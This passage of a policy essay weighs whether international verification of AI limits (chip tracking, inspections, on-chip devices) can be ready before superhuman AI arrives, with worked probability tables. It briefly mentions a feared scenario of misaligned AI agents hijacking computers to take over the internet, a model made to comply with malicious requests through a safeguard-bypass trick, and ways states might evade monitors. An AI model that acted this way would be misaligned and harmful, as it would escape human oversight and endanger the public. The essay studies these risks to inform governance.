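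In the earlier illustration, verification is ready in 2031, the window closes in 2041 and the hold lasts six years, so the critical AI has to arrive between 2031 and 2035. An automated coder arrives in 2029. If a superhuman researcher follows within a year, there are no inspectors yet to stop anyone from training one. If it takes four years, the hold runs from 2033 to 2039 and verification lasts long enough. If it takes eight years, the hold would have to continue until 2043, two years after inspectors lose track of compute. In this example, a slow takeoff helps if the superhuman researcher arrives two to six years after the automated coder.

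Mid-size actors narrow that range from both ends. If bringing their governments into the agreement delays verification by a year, and their untracked chips make it fail two years sooner, the critical AI would have to arrive between 2032 and 2033, three to four years after the automated coder.

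## Estimating when verification could be ready

A handful of companies still make nearly all the chips that governments would track under an AI agreement, but no such agreement is in force. Governments may miss the opportunity this concentration gives them if either working verification methods or a signed agreement isn't ready until the mid-2030s.

Waiting also leaves inspectors with more compute to account for. If all of Nvidia's 2026 output goes into use, inspectors who start now will have more than twice as much to cover as inspectors who started a year ago.

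### What inspectors could do now

Some methods need almost no new technology. Satellites can photograph large data centres and measure the heat they give off. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, and chipmakers' sales records show who bought their chips. IFP wants American agencies to use such sources to track foreign compute, much as they track nuclear material in support of the International Atomic Energy Agency. With the other side's consent, inspectors could also start counting chips and installing cameras.

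*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds two methods that rely on people who work in AI. Governments could protect and reward staff who report violations, and inspectors could interview staff. Both methods need little preparation, but how well they would work is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a cheating government needs and how loyal they are. If each accomplice independently had a 1% chance of reporting the violation, a project with 200 accomplices would have an 87% chance of exposure, while a project with 20 would have an 18% chance.

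These methods reveal little about what a site is computing, apart from what staff may report, so they suit blunt rules such as shutdowns. An inspector can confirm that a data centre is switched off by checking its power supply. But if an agreement allows a company to serve customers and not to automate AI research, the inspector has to know how the company is using its chips. IFP thinks a reliable agreement made today would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns.

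### Methods that need development

The quickest technical measure to add is probably a cap on the data connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give groups of 128 chips as an example, and expect the cap to need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations and about six years to reach 10^25. The cap is therefore much better at preventing training runs like today's largest than at enforcing the MIRI limit.

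Other methods are meant to reveal what the chips are doing. A meter can record a data centre's power draw, and software can infer from the pattern whether the chips are training a model or answering users' requests. IFP lists metering among the relevant technologies because it can work without sensitive information leaving the building. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, since a cheating state could try to disguise one kind of work as another. They think metering would work better if inspectors could temporarily access the owner's code and learn which power patterns go with which kinds of work.

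Re-running a sample of the owner's work gives stronger evidence, but it requires computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". AI chips also don't always produce the same output when they repeat a calculation, so the verifier has to tell harmless differences from signs of a falsified log. Baker and colleagues point out that an owner might also design code or data to fool the check.

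Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips, copy the data passing through and compare it with the work the owner has declared. A related design puts a secure processor beside each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Two years later, IFP says that most promising verification technologies are not yet working prototypes. The estimate may still be right, because they assumed that somebody would do the work, but the two years should run from the start of a serious project.

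### Why secure chips would come last

Baker and colleagues say that building the checks into the chip would leave the least room for error. Some AI chips already have a version of this, called confidential computing, which protects data and code while the chip is using them. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

Both sides would need to be able to examine the design of a better chip, and inspectors would have to confirm that the factory had followed it without adding a hidden weakness. The American and Chinese governments would be unlikely to trust assurances about this from each other's chip companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei. Chip designers would then have to add the new features to their leading products.

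Even after that, the older chips would remain. Total compute grew roughly 2.4-fold in 2026, assuming all of Nvidia's output went into use. If it kept growing at that rate and every new chip had the secure features, older chips would provide 41% of the world's compute after one year, 17% after two and 7% after three. Although their share would shrink, the number of older chips would hardly fall. One in ten thousand of today's roughly 39 million H100-equivalents is 3,900, more than enough to complete a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. An agreement that relied on secure chips would still need some way to monitor the old ones, modify them or take them out of use.

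### How much weight the estimates can bear

The best-known figure is five years, from Harack and colleagues, who rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
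| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

For data centres, they propose installing special-purpose verification hardware and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that would analyse the evidence without exposing secrets. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small sites at little cost, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and an agreement may have to cover even that work. A deal that exempted military computing might be easier to verify, but it would leave an obvious place to cheat.

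Scher and Thiergart chose five years as the period for the comparison, so it is better read as a generous allowance than as a forecast of when the work would finish. Elsewhere they say "a few years". They call their estimates rough and base them on published research and discussions with experts. They think many agreements could feasibly be verified even very soon, given enough political will, but say that the vast majority of methods need years of research first.

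Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews. They describe readiness mainly in terms of unsolved engineering problems, and they found a plausible way to address every problem they identified. They expect that until engineers make substantial progress on these problems, states could probably get around both the checks built into chips and those attached to them.

The three reports give the same order in which methods would become ready, but they are not fully independent. Aaron Scher worked on the first two, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, worked on the reports by Harack and Baker. None of the estimates comes from a completed project, because nobody has yet tested a full verification system against a state trying to defeat it.

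Even a mature version of the verification system that Baker and colleagues describe might not be enough for the strictest treaty proposals. They consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. That fits a limit of about 10^25 operations, but 320 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit in 90 days.

### A very small field

IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and it considers none of the methods mature. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would decide what inspectors need to be able to check and by when, then fund teams to build the tools.

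Equipment is a major bottleneck. One advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP wants AI and cloud companies to donate hardware for shared test beds, where researchers could try to break their own devices and each other's.

It also proposes a contest in which each team would run real AI work on its own small cluster of less than a megawatt, under a mock agreement with the other teams. A team could win a prize by breaking the agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken it. The contest seems to be the most useful part of the programme, because it would produce evidence about cheating that the existing estimates lack.

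The consortium would then coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre, to test whether the separate devices work together at a reasonable cost. IFP expects this to take a series of pilot projects in which intelligence agencies look for ways around the checks. It also wants DARPA, the American military's research agency, to run its own programme. The precedent is Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests.

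### How long a deal would take

Governments took about three years to negotiate the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and almost two more to bring it into force. If talks on a comparable AI treaty began in early 2027 and followed the same schedule, the treaty would take effect around the start of 2032. Its negotiators would also face a harder task in one respect, because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed when governments negotiated the nuclear treaty.

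One AI policy forecaster expects events to look more like the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers made the main decisions over thirteen days. In this scenario, a president becomes seriously worried about superintelligence and calls an emergency meeting. The government spends two to four weeks choosing a strategy and reaching a first deal with China. That deal lasts about three months and sets strict requirements for the largest data centres, so that nobody can train an AI capable of recursive self-improvement. The two sides check compliance with spies, satellites and inspectors, and accept intrusive measures they would normally refuse. Meanwhile, a huge emergency programme builds the tools for a lasting agreement that includes other countries.

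I find the first few weeks of this scenario more convincing than the three months that follow. Two frightened governments could agree on a crude deal very quickly. But if the tools for a lasting agreement take even two years to build, the governments would have to sustain the interim deal for about eight times its planned length. Intrusive inspections and idle data centres would become harder to defend as the original alarm faded.

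### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

Talks between the U.S. and Chinese governments have moved quickly by diplomatic standards, but they have not reached verification. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in late September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that a Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

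The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that within a week of the summit, President Trump rejected those calls and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more positive in November, saying the two countries would use the dialogue planned for that month to share testing methods and set up the channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

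Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

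Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader agreement on AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator and the article gave few details. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

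Harack and colleagues rate a subject close to military AI as the hardest to verify, even after five years of work. Sharing testing methods is much easier to verify, but it doesn't limit anyone's AI development. IFP suggests using the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept, and whether the two governments or a third party should carry out the checks. This modest step could save time later, even if neither government wants a limit now.

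### Whether to build the tools before a deal

The forecaster who expects a crisis would postpone most work on elaborate hardware and cryptography until after a first deal. By the forecaster's count, fewer than 100 people work seriously on monitoring and verifying advanced AI, and a crisis could multiply that number by a hundred or a thousand. A government in a hurry also would not trust an unfamiliar device. The few people working on verification now should therefore prepare what a government could use immediately, such as inspection procedures, satellite monitoring, records of where chips went and advice on how to bargain with China.

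IFP favors building the advanced tools now because the available tools determine what governments can agree to. It warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could simply mean pausing it. With them, governments could restrict the most dangerous research while companies kept serving customers and developing medicines. Working tools might also make a deal more likely. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

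Both positions call for prizes and better intelligence, and IFP accepts that agencies would have to do much of the checking if a deal came early. They differ mainly over how much of today's small workforce should work on tools that will take years to finish.

That choice depends on the timeline. The forecaster's advice assumes that a crisis could come before anyone finishes the advanced tools. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in late 2027, even a two-year project that starts today will be too late for the first deal. IFP's advice makes more sense if there are at least two or three years left. The forecasts it cites for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2032, and 2032 would leave time for most of its programme. IFP also chose proposals it thinks would be worthwhile even if the danger never appeared.

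Extra people speed up some kinds of work more than others. Fifty people working for five years put in 250 person-years. A workforce of 5,000 would match that in less than three weeks, but nobody could design, manufacture, test and install a new device in that time. Scher and Thiergart say that some of the research has to happen in sequence, so it must begin early. They would start with secure devices attached to chips, data centres that both sides trust, and the tracking of existing chips. The forecaster's case for waiting is stronger for cryptographic methods, which a large emergency workforce could develop mostly in software.

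### Two ready dates

The estimate for crude methods is the end of 2027, assuming that something persuades both governments to act by about May 2027. They would then need about a month to agree, and perhaps another six for each side to declare its chips, admit inspectors to the largest sites and check the declarations against sales records. The six-month figure is a judgement. Neither government is close to deciding to act, and each month of delay in that decision would delay verification by about a month.

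The estimate for mature methods, which could enforce narrow limits on how companies use their chips, is the start of 2032. Five years of serious work from the beginning of 2027 would end then, and so would a treaty process as long as the nuclear one. Retrofitted devices might be ready for production by 2029, but if 20 million processors needed covering and one device could serve eight of them, finishing in two years would mean installing about 3,400 devices a day.

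If serious work starts only after a crude deal at the end of 2027, the same five years would run to the end of 2032. Emergency funding could shorten that, though it would probably speed up the research more than the manufacturing and installation.

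## Calculating whether the window suffices

The verification window is long enough if checks are ready by the time the critical AI would otherwise arrive (R ≤ A) and still work when the holding period ends (A + H ≤ C). Planners can usually only estimate the dates R, A and C, but they choose the length of the holding period, H, when they decide what a limit on AI is for.

### How long the limit has to hold

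Amodei wants only an extra year or two before AI models reach critical levels of capability, and proposes three steps to gain that time while training continues. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. AI companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step whether or not others follow.

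Evaluators inside a company can see how it trains its models, which inspectors can't learn from counting chips, so a hold this short might need little new hardware. But evaluators learn nothing about companies that refuse to admit them, and the third step would still require a way to check Chinese developers. Even this plan may come late. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. That period ends about three months before even crude verification could be ready.

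*AI 2040: Plan A* needs verification to hold for much longer. According to Axios' *First look* (July 2026), its premise is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The stages below come from Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), and the last column is an inference about what each stage requires.

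| Years | What happens to AI | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China pause all new training but keep running existing models | Nobody is training |
| 2030–2035 | Research restarts in the open, and AI gradually reaches the level of top experts | All training stays within agreed limits |
| 2035–2040 | Capabilities stay at that level while researchers work on safety | Nobody is using expert-level AI to build something stronger |
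| From 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and a careful move to superintelligence begins | The new systems are safe enough to continue |

The first checks are simple. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their purchases, chip factories declare their sales, and each government sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Within a year, the governments have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Inspectors can't trace about 1% of chip sales to a final location. They later find half of those chips with the help of satellite images, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to people who report the rest.

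By the scenario's figures, the remaining 0.5% is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. In 90 days, those chips could complete a training run of about 4 × 10^27 operations, 40 times the 10^26 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. A large hidden run would therefore still be possible under Plan A, which relies instead on legitimate developers having hundreds of times as much compute, so that hidden projects progress too slowly to matter.

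Chip production continues under Plan A. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) explains that auditors from both countries would work in the chip factories and ensure that every new chip went to a licensed data centre, where special devices would monitor its use. Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, thinks those devices could be ready in one or two years. The planners choose to get most of their progress from more chips instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. By 2034 the world in the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents, about 1,500 times today's stock. At that scale, an error of one chip in 100,000 would leave 600,000 chips unaccounted for.

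People would also have to live with this monitoring for more than a decade. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could read almost everything people ask an AI. Plan A's firm guarantee that operators keep no records would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and a weaker guarantee would cover another 100 million. One of the planners replied that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more private use.

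Alexander gives three reasons for finishing within a decade or two:

- Agreements between rivals break down. Russia and the United States let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Inspectors might miss 1.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using them could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university-sized computer might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI.

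The shortest acceptable hold depends on how long safety research takes, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish the work in a decade, but thinks a few years might be enough with a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers. Plan A allows the pause to continue if the problem is still unsolved in 2040, so ten years is the plan's minimum holding period.

### How a successful limit uses up the window

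A limit on AI development doesn't automatically stop anyone from building chip factories or finding better algorithms, so the window for verification can close while the limit is in force. Suppose the critical AI would arrive in 2030 and the window closes in 2035. Without a limit, the closing date hardly matters, because the AI arrives while almost every chip is still easy to track. But a ten-year limit that begins in 2030 has to be verified until 2040, and inspectors would lose track of compute halfway through.

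An agreement can reduce this problem by covering chip factories and research as well. If that postpones closure by d years, the second condition becomes:

A + H ≤ C + d

Each year of postponement therefore helps as much as taking a year off the holding period.

Chip factories are easier to cover than research, provided China admits auditors. Scher and colleagues would ban research that threatens verification, but someone would still have to decide which research does. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage from Plan A in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two leaders bargain and threaten each other until China gives in. The essay objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. One of the planners replied that governments would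 have to handle them case by case, and that this would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but governments would have to settle many such disputes correctly to sustain a ten-year hold.

In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant guessed that regulators could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If methods improve sixfold a year, the compute needed falls from 32,000 chips to 320 in 2.6 years. Slowing progress by a factor of two would double that to about five years, which covers half of Plan A's hold.

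The participant would prefer to destroy many of the existing AI chips, the advanced factories and the EUV machines. Even if the agreement then failed, countries might need 10–20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. A contributor to the scenario suggested the milder option of heavily restricting the chip supply while letting algorithms improve, and guessed that this would often gain 15–30 years. Both estimates are rough, but they are much longer than the delay anyone expects from restricting research. The planners' main worry about dismantling the industry is that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which would hardly matter under Plan A, could become powerful if nobody else had many.

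Tom Davidson would rather halt construction of data centres and chip factories and let software advance slowly. He argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that Plan A makes a breakdown more dangerous every year. Under Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start one.

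Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's new data centres. China would build its data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily reach them. Davidson doubts that either government would act within hours, especially since it would lose its own data centres too. He also accepts that his alternative has a serious weakness, because improved software, unlike new data centres, leaks to hidden projects. Without strong secrecy, his version could close the window sooner by reducing the compute those projects need.

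### The illustrative calculation

The numbers below are illustrative. They roughly follow the estimates in earlier sections, but every percentage is a judgement, and readers who disagree can substitute their own and repeat the calculation.

The window closes in 2030 (20% chance), 2035 (50%) or 2043 (30%). The last date is three years after the late estimate for Chinese self-sufficiency, to allow for China staying in an agreement for some time after it stops needing foreign chips. The critical AI is a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives on one of four dates:

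| Arrival | Short view | Long view |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 5% |
| 2029 | 35% | 10% |
| 2032 | 15% | 25% |
| 2038 | 10% | 60% |

This calculation assumes that crude methods are ready in 2027 and mature ones in 2029. The 2029 date is optimistic. It fits Alexander's estimate of one or two years for the monitoring devices, but the estimate for a complete system was the start of 2032. For now, the calculation also treats the dates as independent, so an early arrival does not change the estimate of when the window will close.

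For each arrival date, add the holding period and find the chance that the window is still open:

| Arrival | Two-year hold ends | Window still open | Ten-year hold ends | Window still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | 100% | 2037 | 30% |
| 2029 | 2031 | 80% | 2039 | 30% |
| 2032 | 2034 | 80% | 2042 | 30% |
| 2038 | 2040 | 30% | 2048 | 0% |

Then multiply each of these chances by the chance of that arrival date, and add up the results. With a two-year hold and crude methods, every arrival date passes the readiness condition. The short view gives:

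(0.40 × 1.00) + (0.35 × 0.80) + (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.83

The long view gives:

(0.05 × 1.00) + (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.25 × 0.80) + (0.60 × 0.30) = 0.51

If an agreement needs mature methods, a 2027 arrival fails the readiness condition, so the first term in each sum drops out. The same steps give the ten-year results.

| Hold and methods | Short view | Long view |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, crude methods | 83% | 51% |
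| Two years, mature methods only | 43% | 46% |
| Ten years, crude methods | 27% | 12% |

### What the results mean for the central claim

The first result supports the claim that short timelines favour verification. If AI arrives in 2027, a two-year hold would end before even the earliest closing date. On the short view, that arrival has a 40% chance. On the long view, AI most likely arrives in 2038, when the window has probably already closed.

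However, this result depends on counting a tie as a pass, since crude methods and a 2027 arrival fall in the same year. The estimate for crude methods is the end of 2027, while the November forecasts put the median arrival of a superhuman researcher around October. A delay of a few months could therefore remove most of the advantage.

When only mature methods will do, the order reverses and the long view does better by three points, a difference too small to mean much by itself. Even a 9% chance that crude methods would be ready and good enough for a 2027 arrival would bring the two views level again. But if mature methods take until 2032, the long view leads by 38% to 15%, and crude methods would need about a 42% chance of being good enough to close the gap. How much short timelines help therefore depends heavily on whether governments would accept blunt measures, such as shutting down data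 centres, while engineers finish the better tools.

With a ten-year hold, the short view again gives the higher chance of success, but 27% is poor for an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe. No forecast of AI's arrival could raise that chance above 30%, because a hold that starts in 2027 or later can succeed only if the window stays open until 2043. For a plan this long, postponing closure is more useful than learning exactly when AI will arrive. If covering factories and research postponed every closing date by five years, the chance would rise to 68% on the short view and 38% on the long view.

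Another part of the central claim is that a slow takeoff with many mid-size actors closes the window too soon. In the earlier illustration, such actors delayed verification by a year and made it fail two years sooner. Making the same changes here cuts the two-year results with crude methods from 83% to 36% on the short view and from 51% to 34% on the long view. The drop is larger on the short view because verification is no longer ready for a 2027 arrival.

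### When the dates affect each other

The arrival and closing dates are not independent, because some causes that bring AI sooner also close the window sooner. The next table shows how much this could matter. The first column of results always pairs the earliest arrivals with the earliest closing dates, and the last column pairs them with the latest. Throughout the table, each date has the same overall probability as before, and crude methods are assumed to be enough.

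| Hold and view | Dates move together | Independent | Dates move in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, short view | 100% | 83% | 80% |
| Two years, long view | 55% | 51% | 40% |
| Ten years, short view | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| Ten years, long view | 0% | 12% | 30% |

If the date AI arrives and the date the window closes move together, a short hold is more likely to succeed and a long one is less likely to. A two-year hold fails mostly when AI arrives late and the window closes early, and a ten-year hold succeeds only when AI arrives early and the window closes late. Both combinations become less common. Real dates would fall between these extremes, but probably closer to moving together, because three of the four causes below move them in the same direction.

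| Cause | Arrival of the critical AI | Closing date | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster algorithmic progress | Sooner | Sooner | Little direct effect |
| AI that helps to design and make chips | Little change at first | Sooner | Little direct effect |
| A spending boom | Sooner | Sooner | Later, if more governments must agree |
| Tighter chip controls | Later in China, little change for the leader | Later this decade, perhaps sooner in the 2030s | Could go either way |

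Algorithmic progress has the most direct effect on both dates. A method that lets a leading company build a superhuman AI researcher with a third of the compute also lets a hidden project build one with a third of the chips, once the method leaks. Someone who expects such an AI in 2027 because methods are improving quickly should also expect the window to close earlier than if they were improving slowly. Combining short arrival dates with a slow estimate for falling compute needs would overstate the chance that the window suffices, because it would include the earlier arrival but ignore the earlier closing.

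AI-assisted chipmaking is a particular problem for long holds, because AI has to be fairly capable before it can help much. The estimates for Chinese self-sufficiency assume human engineers do most of the work. During Plan A's hold, AI reaches the level of top experts and robots take over much of manufacturing. Davidson warns they could build new chip factories quickly. If this help moved the closing date from 2043 to 2038, the chance that a ten-year hold succeeds would fall from 27% to 12% on the short view, and from 12% to under 2% on the long view. The results for a two-year hold would hardly change, unless AI arrived in 2038.

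A spending boom pays for larger training runs and speeds up research, but it also puts chips in more places. Epoch AI counted the first notable AI model trained with over 10^26 operations in February 2025, and extrapolated that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of the estimates behind such counts are too high. Even with half as many models, inspectors would have far more developers to watch than in 2025, and there would probably be more governments to persuade.

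Chip controls are harder to classify because they could move more than one date, and a planner who models them by moving only one will almost certainly get the wrong answer. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time and leverage, alongside a large programme to develop verification. If enforcement worked, the controls would leave fewer chips in unknown places this decade, but they might also hasten Chinese self-sufficiency in the next. Their effect on readiness depends on whether they persuade China to negotiate or convince it that the United States only wants to stay ahead.

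Readiness also depends on how AI progresses. A year of alarming AI developments could persuade governments to act sooner, but this would help only if it came before the critical AI. It would help most under the short view, in which crude methods have to be ready in 2027.

### Common errors

The most tempting mistake is probably to compare only medians. In the example, the window's median closing date is 2035, and the median arrival date is 2029 on the short view and 2038 on the long view. These dates alone would suggest that a two-year hold works on the short view and fails on the long view, but the actual chances that it works are 83% and 51%. Real forecasts, such as those Lifland and colleagues published in August, differ even more in their tails. An argument that gives one year for AI and one year for chips, without ranges, is likely to contain this error.

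A large American lead in compute doesn't show that verification will work. People make this mistake too when they cite Huawei's small output, or the ratio of American to Chinese chips, without saying how many chips inspectors could find. In Plan A, the lead shrinks a great deal while inspectors learn far more about where the chips are. According to Davidson's essay, the United States has 80% of the world's compute and China has 8% before the deal, compared with 35% and 20% in 2040. Conversely, a rival with 1% of the world's chips could have all of them in places that nobody has inspected.

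AI could arrive within a year or two, while TSMC still makes nearly all the best chips, but it may still arrive before any inspectors do. TSMC's dominance bears only on the closing date, so concluding from it that verification will be easy ignores readiness. In the example, ignoring readiness overstates the chance that the window suffices by 40 percentage points on the short view. Treating a deal as certain is a milder form of this mistake. All the results above assume that governments have agreed by the ready date. Hamamoto reports that five of Plan A's authors put the chance of their plan happening at between 3% and 15%. Someone who gives a deal one chance in ten would have to cut the 83% to about 8%.

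Finally, people say that the window is open until some date without saying how long they need the agreement to hold. Leaving out the holding period is the same as setting it to zero. The result is then the chance that inspectors can still track compute on the day the critical AI would have arrived, which is 90% on the short view and 53% on the long view with crude methods. Those figures are close to the results for Amodei's one or two years but far too high for Plan A's ten. A twenty-year hold, which is within the range the MIRI draft considers, fails for every combination of dates in the example unless the agreement also postpones the window's closure by at least four years.

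## How researchers' timeline views shape their urgency and advice

People who expect advanced AI soon usually want governments to act soon, but they disagree about what to do. Some would send inspectors to data centres as quickly as possible, others would cut off a rival's chip supply, and others think it is already too late for hardware policy to matter. Their advice also depends on how long they think each policy takes to work and whether they think China would accept a limit.

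### Whether chip policy comes too late

A 2025 online debate on this question began with the essay, described earlier, whose author thinks policy on chip production comes too late in a fast takeoff and matters little in a gradual one. New factories and power stations take too long to build to affect a takeoff before 2028. In a gradual takeoff, chips will go to whoever can earn the most from them. On this view, an export ban works like a heavy tax, raising the price of chips in China without keeping them out.

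A critic who works on chip export policy replied that this left out the years in between. China probably can't catch up in chipmaking before 2035, so controls could matter a lot if takeoff comes between 2025 and 2035. They could matter even if some chips got through, because with ten times China's compute, the United States could run ten times as many copies of an equally good model. The critic compared this with sanctions on Russian oil, which Russia still sells, but for $15–20 a barrel less than the world price.

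A second critic said new restrictions on chips could start to affect Chinese AI models within about two years. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment would take about five, because a factory has to install the equipment and make chips with it before anyone can train a model on them.

The essay's author conceded that export controls on chips probably matter, even if policy on where to build factories doesn't. One reason was that buyers can't check a finished chip for hidden weaknesses, so American and Chinese companies won't treat each other's chips as interchangeable. Another was that renting chips abroad is harder for Chinese companies than the author had assumed. But the author still objected that controls that start to work in 2030 don't help people who expect takeoff by then. If takeoff is very close, the author thought, cooperation to prevent loss of control matters most, and fights over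 hardware make that cooperation harder.

That objection has since become stronger. In 2025 the second critic could cite forecasters whose median dates for automated coding were 2029 and the early 2030s. A chip control adopted in December 2026 would start to work around the end of 2028, several months after the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the middle distribution given earlier. An equipment control would start to work around the end of 2031. Restrictions on rented chips work faster, because a developer loses the compute as soon as the provider cuts off access.

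Both critics were defending denial, which affects a rival mainly by keeping it from getting more chips. Inspectors can start with the chips that already exist, so these delays are less of a problem for verification.

### Building a lead or negotiating a limit

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and concludes that the United States should secure its lead now. Its May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the American government has tightened chip controls, stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models and sped up the use of AI in democracies. In the other, it has done none of this, and Chinese developers have caught up or pulled ahead. Anthropic thinks prompt action could lock in a lead of 12–24 months.

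Part of the argument is that companies in a close race may skip safety precautions to release sooner, and that governments may hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations in 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

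The timing of this plan is tight. With a two-year delay, a chip control adopted in May 2026 would take effect in mid-2028, the same year Anthropic expects transformative AI. Measures against distillation and rented chips could work sooner. The lead is also only just long enough. By the lag rule, a Chinese developer 12 months behind would miss a nine-month takeoff but would join an 18-month one.

Anthropic also expects a continuing contest with no finish line. In that case, a lead in 2028 is especially valuable only if it grows by itself. Anthropic argues that it would, because a developer with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI that does research strengthens the effect. The advice therefore assumes a fast takeoff as well as an early date. Following it would also help Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors.

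Some Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter to the US government requesting an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, not an immediate slowdown. The signers reasoned that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing those means before the government got involved.

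This request makes sense under a wide range of timelines, since the option to slow down could be valuable even if nobody uses it. But the signers also wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that is right, the simplest tools matter most, because more complex ones won't be ready in time.

Amodei went further in September and asked for slower progress now. The model for the embedded evaluators he wants is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements:

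- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help
- limits on the pace of frontier development

Dario Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also backs the MATCH Act, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

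Mowshowitz supports the bills as far as he knows them but objects to the strategy behind them. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that its safety practices will influence other companies, but he argues that this also pushes those companies to race. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though he thinks such a company has less influence.

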